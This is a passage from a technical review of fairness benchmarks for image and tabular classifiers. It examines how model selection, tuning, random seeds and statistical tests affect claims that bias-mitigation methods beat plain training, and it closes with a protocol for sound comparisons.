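RandAugment had almost the opposite results. It landed in the optimal zone on all seven test sets, although on HAM10000 the worst-off group's AUC was the same as ERM's to two decimal places. Yet the gap widened on five of the seven:

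- CelebA, by 0.04 points
- UTKFace, by 0.08
- Waterbirds, by 0.27
- FairFace, by 0.57
- HAM10000, by 0.88 (a gap in AUC)

With augmentation, the accuracy gap between groups narrowed only on Facet and Fitzpatrick17k. Most of the changes in the gap are too small to matter much in practice, but they do not fit the paper's claim that augmentation consistently improves parity, at least if parity means equal accuracy.

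### Which claims of beating plain training hold

Counting the test sets on which each of the two methods scored better than ERM shows how much the verdict depends on the measure.

| Measure | GapReg | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7, with one tie |
| Demographic parity | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Gap in accuracy or AUC | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Worst-group accuracy or AUC | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7, with one tie |
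| Overall accuracy or AUC | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

The same pattern appears across the benchmark. RandAugment had the best average rank for both overall performance and the worst-off group. GroupDRO had the best average rank for the gap, and MCDP, another penalty method, had the best for equalised odds and demographic parity.

There is therefore good evidence that, on familiar data, mitigation makes error rates or rates of positive predictions more equal than ERM does. Penalizing gaps can achieve both, and Zhang and colleagues were able to reduce the differences in error rates to zero. Smaller gaps don't show whether anyone is better off, so studies should report each group's scores as well.

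The evidence that fairness methods help the worst-off group is much weaker for broad groups, such as men and women, where the reliable gains came mainly from augmentation, with some from simple balancing on chest X-rays. It is stronger when groups combine a sensitive attribute with a label, as in Zietlow and colleagues' four-group test and the earlier results for DFR on spurious correlations.

The strictest claim is that a method improves on ERM without harming any group. In NH-Fair, this held on all seven test sets only for RandAugment, which was not designed to make models fairer.

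## How much tuning, model selection and random seeds decide the winner

A method's measured gain over plain training (ERM) depends partly on how good the plain model was. Researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. If they train ERM with poor settings, pick its final model with a rule that ignores groups, or get an unlucky run, the new method can seem to improve fairness when it has achieved very little. Tan and colleagues think this problem is common. They point out that many studies use the same training settings for every method and dataset, and that some then claim state-of-the-art fairness.

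The available evidence shows how much the scores of ERM and competing methods change when researchers change the selection rule, the training settings or the random seed. This is a less direct test than rerunning a large sample of published comparisons with a stronger baseline.

### Three rules for choosing the final model

Tuning produces many versions of the same algorithm, and someone has to pick one using validation data. Suppose the hospital trains its pneumonia model by ERM with four different settings, then tests each version on 800 younger and 200 older patients. These results are invented:

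| Run | Under 70 | 70 and over | Overall | Worst group | Distance to the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 92.0% | 80% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 93% | 86% | 91.6% | 86% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 88% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 87.5% | 7.0 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 7.5 |

The most common rule is to choose the run with the best overall score, here run 1. Older patients make up a fifth of the total, so their score of 80% barely lowers the overall score.

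Minimax Pareto selection picks the model with the highest worst-group score among those on the Pareto front. Runs 3 and 4 tie at 87.5%, but run 3 is better for younger patients and just as good for older ones, so run 4 is not on the front and the rule picks run 3. The Pareto condition matters only for ties like this one, because a model that did better for both groups would also have a higher worst-group score.

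The third rule uses the distance to the ideal point, or DTO. The ideal point combines the best score that any run achieved for each group, here 95% and 87.5%. If $M_a^*$ is that best score and $M_a(h)$ is model $h$'s score for group $a$, the rule picks the model with the smallest

$$\text{DTO}(h) = \sqrt{\sum_a \big(M_a^* - M_a(h)\big)^2}$$

Run 2 falls short by 2 points for younger patients and 1.5 for older ones, so its distance is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, and DTO selects it by a wide margin. DTO weights every group equally, regardless of size. Other selection rules serve other purposes. For example, Yang and colleagues choose the network that encodes the least demographic information.

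If a mitigation method had no effect, its four runs could give exactly the same results as ERM's. Researchers who then chose the ERM model by overall score and the mitigated model by minimax Pareto selection would report that worst-group accuracy rose from 80% to 87.5% and that the gap fell from 15 points to half a point.

### What the selection rule changed in the benchmarks

*MEDFAIR* tests these three rules using ERM alone. It tunes ERM in each of the 18 settings, applies every rule to the resulting models, and ranks the rules from 1 (best) to 3.

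| Average rank | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall score | 2.53 | 2.29 | 1.56 |
| Distance to the ideal point | 1.93 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| Minimax Pareto | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.29 |

Minimax Pareto selection was significantly better than selection by overall score on worst-group AUC. It ranked worse on overall AUC, but not significantly so. The average ranks on overall AUC differed by 0.73, and with 18 settings a difference of about 0.78 is needed for significance at the 5% level.

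In the published scores, selecting models by the Pareto rule instead of the overall rule raised worst-group AUC by about one point on average and lowered overall AUC by about half a point. The worst-off group gained in 14 of the 18 settings, but never by more than 0.6 points on the two large chest X-ray collections. The big changes came from small collections, with a gain of 8.0 points on about 300 lung scans split by age and a loss of 6.8 points on 384 eye scans. With so few validation patients, any rule can easily pick the wrong model.

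Selecting ERM by a different rule from the other algorithms would have produced false winners. The benchmark's ten other algorithms, all selected by the Pareto rule, beat ERM on worst-group AUC in 74 of 180 comparisons. They would have won 86 if ERM had been selected by overall AUC instead. The change is modest across the whole benchmark, but on the lung scans split by age, the number of algorithms ahead of ERM would have risen from four to nine, and a researcher with only that dataset could have concluded that almost any mitigation method works.

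Tan and colleagues found that the selection rule mattered less for ERM in their own benchmark. Selecting by DTO instead of overall score changed worst-group performance by 0.1 points or less on six of the seven datasets and raised it by 1.1 points on HAM10000.

For GroupDRO on HAM10000, however, the model selection rule determined whether the method beat ERM. The GroupDRO model with the best overall validation AUC beat ERM on the test images, both overall (89.0 against 88.4) and for the worst-off group (85.2 against 84.7). The benchmark's no-harm rule selected a different GroupDRO model, which scored below ERM on both measures (87.7 and 84.0). The rule is meant to protect both groups, but the model it selected did worse than ERM for both because the validation images were a poor guide to the test images.

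Mismatches like this were common. RandAugment's selected model fell into the same no-harm zone on validation and test data for all seven datasets, but the other 12 methods' selected models did so in only 42 of 83 cases. DFR seemed to help both groups on all seven validation sets but helped both on only two test sets.

### Which training settings matter

Tan and colleagues also studied ERM's training choices separately, to find where a limited tuning budget helps most. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, usually raised overall performance, especially on the smaller datasets. It also tended to help the disadvantaged group, but did not consistently narrow the gap between groups.

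Next they compared four optimisers (the procedures that use gradients to update the network's weights), six batch sizes and four network depths. The table shows the standard deviation of worst-group performance among the options, in points. Each option's score is an average over repeated runs.

| Dataset | Optimiser | Batch size | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| UTKFace | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
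| FairFace | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Facet | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| HAM10000 | 1.34 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 1.15 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| Waterbirds | 1.40 | 1.89 | 1.76 |

With all five of the benchmark's measures counted, the optimiser made the most difference in 23 of 35 cases. The best optimiser varied by dataset. SGD, the simplest, gave the smallest gap on CelebA, while AdamW did so on Fitzpatrick17k. The usual form of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changed fairness by less than half a point in most cases. The team therefore recommends focusing on the optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained weights, and spending less effort on depth, batch size and weight decay. But they varied the learning rate along with other settings, so its separate effect is unclear.

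This advice is a sensible default, but it has exceptions. On Waterbirds, replacing ResNet-18 with the deeper ResNet-50 raised worst-group accuracy from 84.2% to 88.5%. On Fitzpatrick17k, increasing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 images lowered worst-group AUC from 89.5 to 85.5. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) found no evidence that any settings are universally fair or unfair. In its tests of logistic regression, the settings that mattered most for fairness depended on the causal relationships among the input variables.

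The tuning study also suggests that the ERM baseline in NH-Fair's main comparison could have been stronger. For that comparison, NH-Fair tried only two optimisers, SGD and Adam. On Fitzpatrick17k, 12 of the 13 other methods beat the baseline on worst-group AUC. Switching ERM to AdamW raises its worst-group AUC from 88.4 to 90.5, leaving only MCDP ahead, by 0.04 points. On Waterbirds, switching to Adagrad raises ERM's worst-group accuracy from 84.2% to 87.1% and cuts the number of methods ahead of it from ten to two.

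This comparison favours ERM unfairly, because ERM's optimiser was chosen using test results and the other methods might also improve with a better optimiser. On the other five datasets, the two extra optimisers improved ERM by at most half a point. Still, switching the optimiser, which takes one line of code, eliminated nearly every apparent win over ERM on two datasets. Poor tuning could therefore account for many published gains of a point or two, though probably not for DFR's much larger gains on spurious correlations.

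### What happens when every method gets its own tuning

Han and colleagues used a single set of training settings in their benchmark, FFB, to compare mitigation methods evenly, and found that HSIC gave the best compromise between fairness and accuracy. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reran the FFB code for seven methods on seven tabular datasets, varying the batch size, learning rate, network architecture, random seed and strength of each method.

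No method was consistently best. On the Adult census data, HSIC had the best trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity under FFB's settings, but PRemover and DiffDP matched or beat it under others. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well could not learn the task, while the adversarial methods LAFTR and AdvDebias, previously unremarkable, had good fairness scores.

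Some of these reversals have plausible explanations. HSIC compares pairs of people within a batch, so small batches give it fewer pairs to compare. This may explain why it was not the clear winner on COMPAS (criminal justice records) or German (credit applications), two small datasets where training used small batches. LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS, which has the fewest categorical features. FFB's code gives every category its own input column, and Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the resulting long inputs make it harder for LAFTR to learn good features. If so, the benchmark's encoding partly explains LAFTR's low ranking.

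The team then kept only each method's best trade-offs across all settings and seeds. Several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German. The team argues that when methods are this close, users can choose on other grounds, such as running time. On KDDCensus, DiffDP took 6 minutes 50 seconds to train, almost the same as ERM, while HSIC took about ten minutes.

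These results undermine rankings of mitigation methods more than they support ERM. The fairness comparison shows that tuned mitigation methods often match one another, but it leaves out ERM, so it can't show whether tuned ERM matches them too. Taking the best runs across seeds also favors lucky runs, which may have made the methods' results more similar.

### How much fairness changes from one run to the next

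Randomness in training can have a large effect on measured fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same small network 50 times to predict high incomes from US census data. The F1 score barely changed between runs, but the average of the differences between women and men in true and false positive rates varied widely. The variation persisted with three mitigation methods, including reweighting.

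The runs differed in the network's starting weights and the order in which it saw the training data. The team tested each factor separately by tracking fairness from epoch to epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training data). Fairness scores had an average correlation of 0.94 between runs that shared a data order but not starting weights, compared with 0.04 between runs that shared starting weights but not a data order. On CelebA, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.01.

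Predictions for small groups are the least stable. In the census data, women with high incomes were the rarest combination of sex and income. Late in training, after overall accuracy had settled, the share of them whose predictions changed was almost twice that of any other combination. The network shifts towards the mix of people in its most recent batches, and a rare group has few cases to counter that shift.

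Reordering the training data for a single epoch can affect fairness as much as a mitigation method does. Ganesh and colleagues showed this by training finished models for one more epoch on the same data in a new order. When the final batches contained equal numbers of high-income and low-income women, plainly trained models became about as fair as models trained with reweighting or an equalised-odds penalty. When those batches contained three low-income women for every high-income woman, fairness got worse, even in models trained with an equalised-odds penalty. Overall accuracy barely changed.

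Researchers can estimate this variation from a single training run, because the spread of fairness scores over its last 200 epochs closely matched the spread over 200 separate runs. The results come from networks with very few layers, though, and the effect of data order weakened somewhat under dropout, a common form of regularisation. Deep image networks may behave differently.

In the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, ERM's worst-group AUC on HAM10000 had a standard deviation of about 2 points across five runs. If a rival method varies as much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead on that dataset could easily be due to chance. With the same standard deviation and three runs per method, as in *MEDFAIR*, the standard error would be about 1.6 points.

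*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026) reports a similar problem in language models adapted for speech. It compares six training runs that differed only in their seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, results varied 2.7 times as widely as the bootstrap interval from a single run would suggest. Bootstrapping resamples the test cases, so it shows how much a score depends on who was in the test set, but not how much it would change if someone retrained the model.

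Two runs with the same group scores can also treat individuals differently. *Different Horses for Different Courses* reports that, among models of similar accuracy on Adult, predictions changed for 17% of people under ERM and for between 28% and 47% under the seven mitigation methods. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes earlier work in which evaluation choices gave one model very different fairness scores, so that someone could "hack" the metric.

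### Is the tuned baseline still plain training?

A defender of mitigation could argue that the ERM in these benchmarks is not really plain. *MEDFAIR* stops training when the worst group's validation AUC has not improved for five epochs, then uses group scores in the Pareto rule to pick the model. Tan and colleagues select their ERM models by DTO, which also needs group scores. These choices don't change the training objective, but they have the same purpose as mitigation and need some of the same information.

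The objection is right that the baseline should not be called plain training. But at least in *MEDFAIR*, the specialised methods did not significantly beat ERM under the same stopping and selection rules. The benchmarks support ordinary training followed by model selection that takes groups into account, and they give a hospital no reason to ignore groups altogether.

With equal tuning budgets, a method with many settings is less likely to reach its best performance than one with few. In *MEDFAIR*, ERM used all 20 of its search runs to find a good learning rate, while ODR had to spread its 20 over five settings. A simple grid would need 32 runs to try just two values of each of the five. *MEDFAIR* used a more efficient search than a grid, which reduced this disadvantage but did not remove it.

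The rankings suggest that this was not the main reason methods failed to beat ERM. ODR had five settings to tune, yet it ranked slightly ahead of ERM on worst-group AUC on familiar data. Resampling and group-specific heads, like ERM, had only the learning rate to tune, and both ranked behind ERM. Tan and colleagues allowed a much larger budget of 100 to 200 searches for each method on each dataset, depending on the combination's complexity. Most methods still had no reliable lead.

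## What the statistical tests can and cannot show

*MEDFAIR* and Tan and colleagues both conclude from the Friedman and Nemenyi tests that no method significantly beats plain training (ERM). Demšar (2006) recommended this pair of tests to machine learning researchers in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. The tests guard against mistaking a few lucky wins for a real improvement, but with few datasets they can miss real improvements. In two of the three main comparisons, they had almost no chance of detecting one.

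### Why the number of datasets matters

Suppose a researcher trains networks on HAM10000 with ERM and with a bias mitigation method, using 50 random seeds for each. The results can show quite precisely which method does better on those skin images with that test set. They provide very little evidence about other data, because all 100 networks learned from the same images. A claim that the mitigation method helps "in medical imaging" extends to untested datasets, and HAM10000 is only one observation for testing that claim.

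Demšar therefore counts datasets as the sample size. Extra runs on a dataset make its score more reliable, but they don't add observations, because their training data overlap. He knew of no test that could account for this overlap.

Results for SWAD, the weight-averaging method, show how misleading one dataset can be. On PAPILA, a set of 420 eye photographs in *MEDFAIR*, SWAD's worst-group AUC was 13.2 points above ERM's when patients were split by age, but 11.4 points below it when they were split by sex.

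### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests on four methods

The next table shows the worst-group score on each dataset for four of the methods that Tan and colleagues tested, with each method's rank among the four in brackets. FIS stands for fair influential sampling.

| Dataset | RandAugment | ERM | GroupDRO | FIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 83.89 (1) | 83.76 (2) | 83.50 (3) | 79.33 (4) |
| UTKFace | 92.19 (1) | 91.78 (2) | 91.41 (3) | 90.91 (4) |
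| FairFace | 67.69 (1) | 66.34 (2) | 65.22 (3) | 64.59 (4) |
| Facet | 64.94 (1) | 64.25 (2) | 64.07 (3) | 63.53 (4) |
| HAM10000 | 84.67 (1.5) | 84.67 (1.5) | 83.98 (3) | 82.98 (4) |
| Fitzpatrick17k | 90.15 (1) | 88.39 (3) | 90.06 (2) | 87.02 (4) |
| Waterbirds | 84.52 (1) | 84.20 (3) | 84.45 (2) | 82.67 (4) |
| **Average rank** | 1.07 | 2.21 | 2.71 | 4.00 |

If the four methods were equally good, each would have an average rank near 2.5. The Friedman test measures how far the average ranks $R_j$ depart from that value, for $k$ methods and $N$ datasets:

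$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)} \left[ \sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4} \right]$$

The squared average ranks add up to 29.42, so the statistic is 4.2 × (29.42 − 25) = 18.6. If the four methods were equally good, the statistic would exceed about 7.8 only one time in 20, so at least some of them differ.

The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

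$$CD = q \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The value of $q$ rises with the number of methods, because comparing more pairs creates more chances of a false alarm. For four methods at the 5% level, $q$ is 2.569, and the critical difference is 2.569 × √(20/42) = 1.77. FIS is significantly worse than RandAugment (2.93 ranks apart) and barely significantly worse than ERM (1.79). RandAugment's lead of 1.14 ranks over ERM isn't significant, although RandAugment didn't score below ERM on any of the seven datasets.

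A critical difference diagram shows these results on a single line. Each method has a mark at its average rank, a short bar above the line shows the length of the critical difference, and thicker horizontal bars join methods that are not significantly different. For these four methods, one thick bar would run from RandAugment through ERM to GroupDRO, and a second would join GroupDRO to FIS. RandAugment and FIS differ significantly, so GroupDRO can't be equal to both, even though a bar joins it to each. Demšar says that in such a case the data are "not sufficient to reach any conclusion" about the method in the middle.

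### The critical differences in the two benchmarks

Demšar's table of $q$ stops at ten methods, so the values of $q$ for 11 and 13 methods, 3.219 and 3.313, come from dividing the standard studentised range values of 4.552 and 4.685 by √2. The next table ranks methods by worst-group performance.

| Comparison | Methods ($k$) | Datasets or settings ($N$) | Critical difference | Largest possible difference | ERM's average rank | Best lead over ERM |
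|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 13 | 7 | 6.9 | 12 | 6.1 | 2.9 (RandAugment) |
| *MEDFAIR*, familiar data | 11 | 18 | 3.6 | 10 | 5.1 | 2.3 (SWAD) |
| *MEDFAIR*, new data | 11 | 8 | 5.3 | 10 | 3.9 | 2.1 (SWAD) |

The count of 13 includes ERM but not OxonFair.

Given where ERM ranked, the first comparison and the test on *MEDFAIR*'s new data could not have shown any method to be significantly better than ERM for the worst-off group. In the first comparison, a method that came first on all seven datasets would have an average rank of 1. Even if that pushed ERM down one place on every dataset, to 7.1, the lead would be 6.1 ranks, less than the required 6.9. On *MEDFAIR*'s new data, the maximum possible lead was 3.9 ranks, and the test required 5.3. Only the test on familiar data could have shown a significant improvement over ERM, and a method would have needed an average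 rank of about 1.6.

In these tests, no method was significantly worse than ERM for the worst-off group either. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that bias mitigation achieves nothing, any more than it proves that bias mitigation never does harm.

The critical difference shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, so halving it takes four times as many. Tan and colleagues would have needed about 41 datasets for RandAugment's lead to reach significance, and SWAD's lead on familiar data would have needed about 42 settings. Both figures assume that the leads stayed the same as more data were added. Even if the observed leads are the true long-run leads, they would still fall short of significance in about half of studies that size.

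Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. It is easier to calculate for the sign test, which counts wins. Suppose a method truly beats ERM on four datasets out of five. With seven datasets, it has to win on all seven for the result to be significant at the 5% level, and the chance of that is 0.8⁷, or 21%. With 18 independent datasets, it needs 14 wins and has a 72% chance of getting them. Reaching 80% power takes about 20 datasets. These figures are for a single method chosen in advance. A researcher who tries 12 methods and corrects for multiple comparisons needs about 36 datasets for the same power.

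### Testing whether two methods are equally good

A result of "not significantly better" can arise in several different situations. To show that ERM does as well as a rival method, researchers must choose a margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They must then show that the true difference probably falls within it. The usual equivalence test does this with two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin. This amounts to checking that a 90% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely within the margin.

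Using the scores from Tan and colleagues, we can set a margin of one point and subtract ERM's worst-group score from the rival method's on each of the seven datasets. The interval is the average of these differences plus or minus 1.94 standard errors.

| Method compared with ERM | Average difference | 90% interval | Conclusion with a one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | −0.10 | −0.75 to +0.55 | Equivalent on average |
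| RandAugment | +0.67 | +0.18 to +1.15 | Not equivalent; probably a little better |
| DFR | −0.33 | −2.33 to +1.67 | Undecided |

None of the three differs significantly from ERM in the Nemenyi test. GroupDRO does seem to match ERM on average, though the result would be undecided with a half-point margin. DFR's interval is wide because it was 4.9 points better on Waterbirds and 3.9 points worse on FairFace. Calling DFR "as good as ERM" would hide how much the choice between them matters on both datasets.

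These intervals are rough. Demšar warns that methods of this kind assume normally distributed differences, which seven datasets are too few to check, and that one extreme result can dominate the average. They also count a point of accuracy on faces the same as a point of AUC on skin images. They are not corrected for the number of methods compared, so RandAugment's small advantage needs confirmation.

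*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2017), which Demšar co-authored, argues that machine learning should abandon significance tests for Bayesian analysis. This can estimate the probability that a method is better than ERM by more than the margin, worse by more than the margin, or within the margin, but it still needs enough datasets to give a clear answer.

### Comparing every method only with plain training

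The Nemenyi test compares every pair of methods, so it loses statistical power if we only want to know whether any method beats ERM. Thirteen methods form 78 pairs, but only 12 include ERM. The Bonferroni-Dunn test treats ERM as the control and corrects for only those 12 comparisons. It uses the same formula for the critical difference, but with a smaller $q$.

Holm's procedure is slightly more powerful. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

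Demšar shows how much the choice can matter by comparing four versions of a decision tree on 14 datasets. The average rank was 3.14 for the untuned version and 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96 for the three tuned versions.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Nemenyi | No significant differences; the critical difference is 1.25 and the largest difference 1.18 |
| Bonferroni-Dunn | One tuned version beats the untuned one; the critical difference is 1.16 |
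| Holm | Two tuned versions beat the untuned one; their p-values are 0.016 and 0.019, below the limits of 0.017 and 0.025 |

The researcher has to choose the control before seeing the results. Researchers could have chosen ERM in advance for both benchmarks, since one of the main questions from the start was whether anything beats it.

A better choice of test would not have changed the verdicts here. With ERM as the control, the critical difference for Tan and colleagues falls from 6.9 to 6.0, but the best lead over ERM was 2.9. For *MEDFAIR*, it falls from 3.6 to 3.1 on familiar data, where the best lead was 2.3, and from 5.3 to 4.7 on new data, where the best lead was 2.1. Holm's procedure starts with the same limit as Bonferroni-Dunn, so it would find no significant differences either.

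### How the other methods in a study affect the result

Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, raise the more basic objection that the difference in average rank between two methods depends on which other methods are in the study. Adding or removing a third method can therefore change whether the first two differ significantly.

In the scores from Tan and colleagues, for example, FIS did worse than ERM on all seven datasets. Among the four methods in the earlier table, the two are 1.79 ranks apart, which is significant because the test requires 1.77. When all 13 methods are compared, the same scores put them 4.6 ranks apart, but the test then requires 6.9, so the difference is not significant.

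Benavoli and colleagues show that the error can go in either direction. In one invented example, method A beats method B by 30 points on ten datasets and loses by 30 points on ten others, so the two tie when compared alone. When three more methods are added to the comparison, the difference between A and B becomes statistically significant, because the added methods rank between them when B wins but not when A wins. A researcher could cause this by accident by testing a new method alongside several weaker versions of it. Where the new method beats an established one, the weaker versions may beat the established method too and push it further down the ranking.

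In the opposite example, method B is truly better than A, and the study also includes three much stronger methods. With 20 datasets, the sign test detects the difference between A and B 94% of the time, while the test on average ranks detects it less than 5% of the time. The three stronger methods always take the top three ranks, so A and B are never more than one rank apart, but including those methods raises the difference in average rank required for significance.

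The problem also occurs with real data. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on 54 datasets and varied which other methods were included in the study. The difference between the two versions was significant with seven of the ten possible pairs of other methods, and with nine of the ten possible sets of three.

They recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which use only the scores of the two methods being compared. The Wilcoxon test also ranks the sizes of the differences, so larger differences count for more. Researchers still have to correct for the number of comparisons. For the naive Bayes pair, the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of 0.0002 regardless of which other methods are in the study.

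For the two strongest candidates in the fairness benchmarks, these tests give the following results:

| Comparison with ERM on worst-group score | Wins | Sign test | Wilcoxon test | Limit after Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment, seven datasets | 6, with one tie | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| SWAD, 18 familiar settings | 14 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| SWAD, eight new-data settings | 7 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

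RandAugment's result would count as significant on its own. But it was the best of 12 methods, and the corrected limit of 0.004 accounts for the number of methods compared. With seven datasets, neither test can give a p-value below 2/128, or 0.016, so no method could have met that limit. With nine datasets, a method that won on all of them would have met it.

The criticism of average ranks is right, and future benchmarks should address it, but it doesn't establish a best method in the existing ones. SWAD and RandAugment remain promising, but there is too little evidence for either.

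### Overlapping settings, small differences and small groups

The tests assume that the datasets are independent, but the 18 familiar settings in *MEDFAIR* come from only nine datasets. Many of these appear two or three times, with patients split by a different attribute each time. SWAD and ERM don't use the groups when updating the network, so some of these settings nearly repeat the same measurement. On CheXpert, ERM's overall AUC was 88.1, 88.1 and 87.9 with patients split by age, sex and race, and SWAD's was 88.8 for all three.

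Averaging the settings within each dataset leaves SWAD ahead of ERM on seven of nine datasets and raises the sign test p-value from 0.03 to 0.18. With $N$ = 9 datasets, the Nemenyi critical difference also rises, from 3.6 to 5.0 ranks. The eight new-data settings involve only three distinct transfers from one dataset to another. With $N$ = 3, the critical difference is 8.7 ranks, and the largest possible difference is 10.

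Ranks also hide the size of a difference. In Tan and colleagues' CelebA results, the methods ranked second to seventh on worst-group accuracy are within 0.34 points of each other, so a difference that no user would notice could move a method five places. Demšar accepts this loss of information because scores on unrelated datasets may not be comparable, and because ranks keep one exceptionally good result from deciding the overall comparison. A study can avoid most of the problem by reporting the differences in points alongside the ranks.

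Small groups also make AUC unreliable, even before the methods are ranked. In PAPILA, one of the two age groups has about 178 images, of which about 15 show glaucoma. *MEDFAIR* used a fifth of the images for testing, so that group's AUC depends on roughly three glaucoma images. If a model gave one of those three its lowest score instead of its highest, the group's AUC would fall by 33 points. Training with more random seeds would not help, because every network is tested on the same few images.

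Noise also makes fair models look unfair, because a gap can't be negative. Suppose the hospital's pneumonia model truly detects 80% of cases in both age groups, and the test set has 160 younger patients with pneumonia and 50 older ones. The standard errors of the two detection rates are 3.2 and 5.7 points, so the measured gap would be about 5 points on average even though the true gap is zero. A mitigation method can't remove the part of the gap that comes from noise, and an apparent reduction in it on one test set may disappear on the next.

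### The p-value of 10⁻¹¹⁷

Unlike the benchmarks, which reported null results, Yang and colleagues found a highly significant difference between DANN and ERM. They measured how far each method's fairness gap exceeded that of the fairest available network, averaged over the study's 42 combinations of external collection, diagnosis and attribute. This excess was smaller for DANN than for ERM (one-tailed Wilcoxon rank-sum test, p = 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷).

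This test takes two sets of numbers and counts how often a number in one set is lower than a number in the other. With 42 values for each algorithm, the most extreme result is that every DANN value is lower than every ERM value. There are about 1.7 × 10²⁴ ways to divide 84 values into two equal sets, so the smallest possible p-value is about 6 × 10⁻²⁵. With the approximation that software often uses, the smallest possible p-value is larger, about 10⁻¹⁵. The test must therefore have used many more than 42 values for each algorithm.

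The likely explanation is the bootstrap. Yang and colleagues drew 1,000 random resamples of their data to estimate the uncertainty in each average, and the test seems to have treated those 1,000 averages as separate observations. If so, the p-value makes it possible to work out how much the two sets overlapped. Let $s$ be the share of all pairs in which DANN's resampled average is lower than ERM's. For $n$ resamples on each side, the test statistic is approximately

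$$z = \frac{s - 0.5}{\sqrt{(2n+1)/(12n^2)}}$$

A p-value of 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ corresponds to $z$ = 23. With $n$ = 1,000, the denominator is 0.0129, so $s$ is 0.5 + 23 × 0.0129, or about 0.80. The same calculation works for the two results on choosing the network whose features contain the least group information.

| Lower average gap | Compared with | Published p-value | Implied share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
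| DANN | ERM | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 80% |
| Least group information, by accuracy | Smallest familiar gap | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴ | 76% |
| Least group information, by AUC | Smallest familiar gap | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 59% |

So in one pair out of five, ERM's resampled average would be the same as DANN's or lower. If the resamples for the two algorithms were independent, that 20% would be a rough one-sided p-value of 0.20, which is weak evidence. If the test instead pooled 1,000 resamples from each of the 42 combinations, the result would imply that ERM's average was higher in only about 55% of pairs.

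Using more resamples makes the p-value smaller even when the number of patients stays the same. With the same 80% overlap, the p-value would be about 10⁻¹³ with 100 resamples and below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰ with 10,000. The spread of bootstrap resamples measures uncertainty, and testing the resamples against each other removes that uncertainty from the calculation.

The p-value supports the modest claim that DANN's average excess gap was lower than ERM's in these 42 combinations. The evidence could also be stronger than 0.20 implies. If each resample contained the same patients for both algorithms, chance in which patients were drawn would affect both similarly, and the difference between them would vary less across resamples than either average. An interval for that paired difference would show whether the evidence is stronger.

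Even then, the result would apply only to these collections. Generalizing to new hospitals requires a test that treats each hospital as one observation, and the study has only five external collections, two of them from the same town. If DANN beat ERM on all five, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1/32, or about 0.03, but correcting for the five algorithms compared with ERM would lower the significance threshold to 0.01. DANN's advantage is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but five collections are too few to confirm it.

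The study found a correlation of −0.50 between fairness gaps in Boston and elsewhere for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, with a p-value of 0.0044. This is one of 16 correlations, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0031. The evidence that fairness reversed in this case is therefore weaker than it looks. The broader finding that fairness transfers unpredictably is based on the wide range of all 16 correlations, so it doesn't depend on this one.

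### A protocol for a sound claim

A study that wants to show that a method beats ERM, or that it doesn't, could proceed as follows.

1. **State the claim before training anything.** It should name the kind of data, one main measure and the rule for selecting models. "On chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training, the method raises worst-group AUC" is specific enough to test.
2. **Choose a margin in points.** For a screening tool, doctors may be better placed than programmers to decide what difference is too small to matter.
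3. **Count independent sources.** Each dataset contributes one value, with its attributes averaged or one of them chosen in advance. For a claim about transfer, each new hospital contributes one. If the method is likely to win four times out of five, a single comparison needs about 20 sources, and a search among 12 methods needs about 36.
4. **Give ERM the same tuning budget and selection rule as its rivals.** Averaging several seeds gives one score per method on each dataset, and the spread between seeds belongs in the results.
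5. **Check the size of every group by label.** A dataset with three sick patients in one group can't support a claim about that group's AUC, so it should be left out of the main test before anyone sees the scores.
6. **Compare each method directly with ERM.** The Wilcoxon test suits differences that are roughly symmetrical, and the sign test suits the rest. Holm's procedure then corrects for the number of methods.
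7. **Publish each group's difference from ERM on every dataset, in points.** Intervals should come from resampling whole datasets as well as the patients within them, with the same resample used for both methods.
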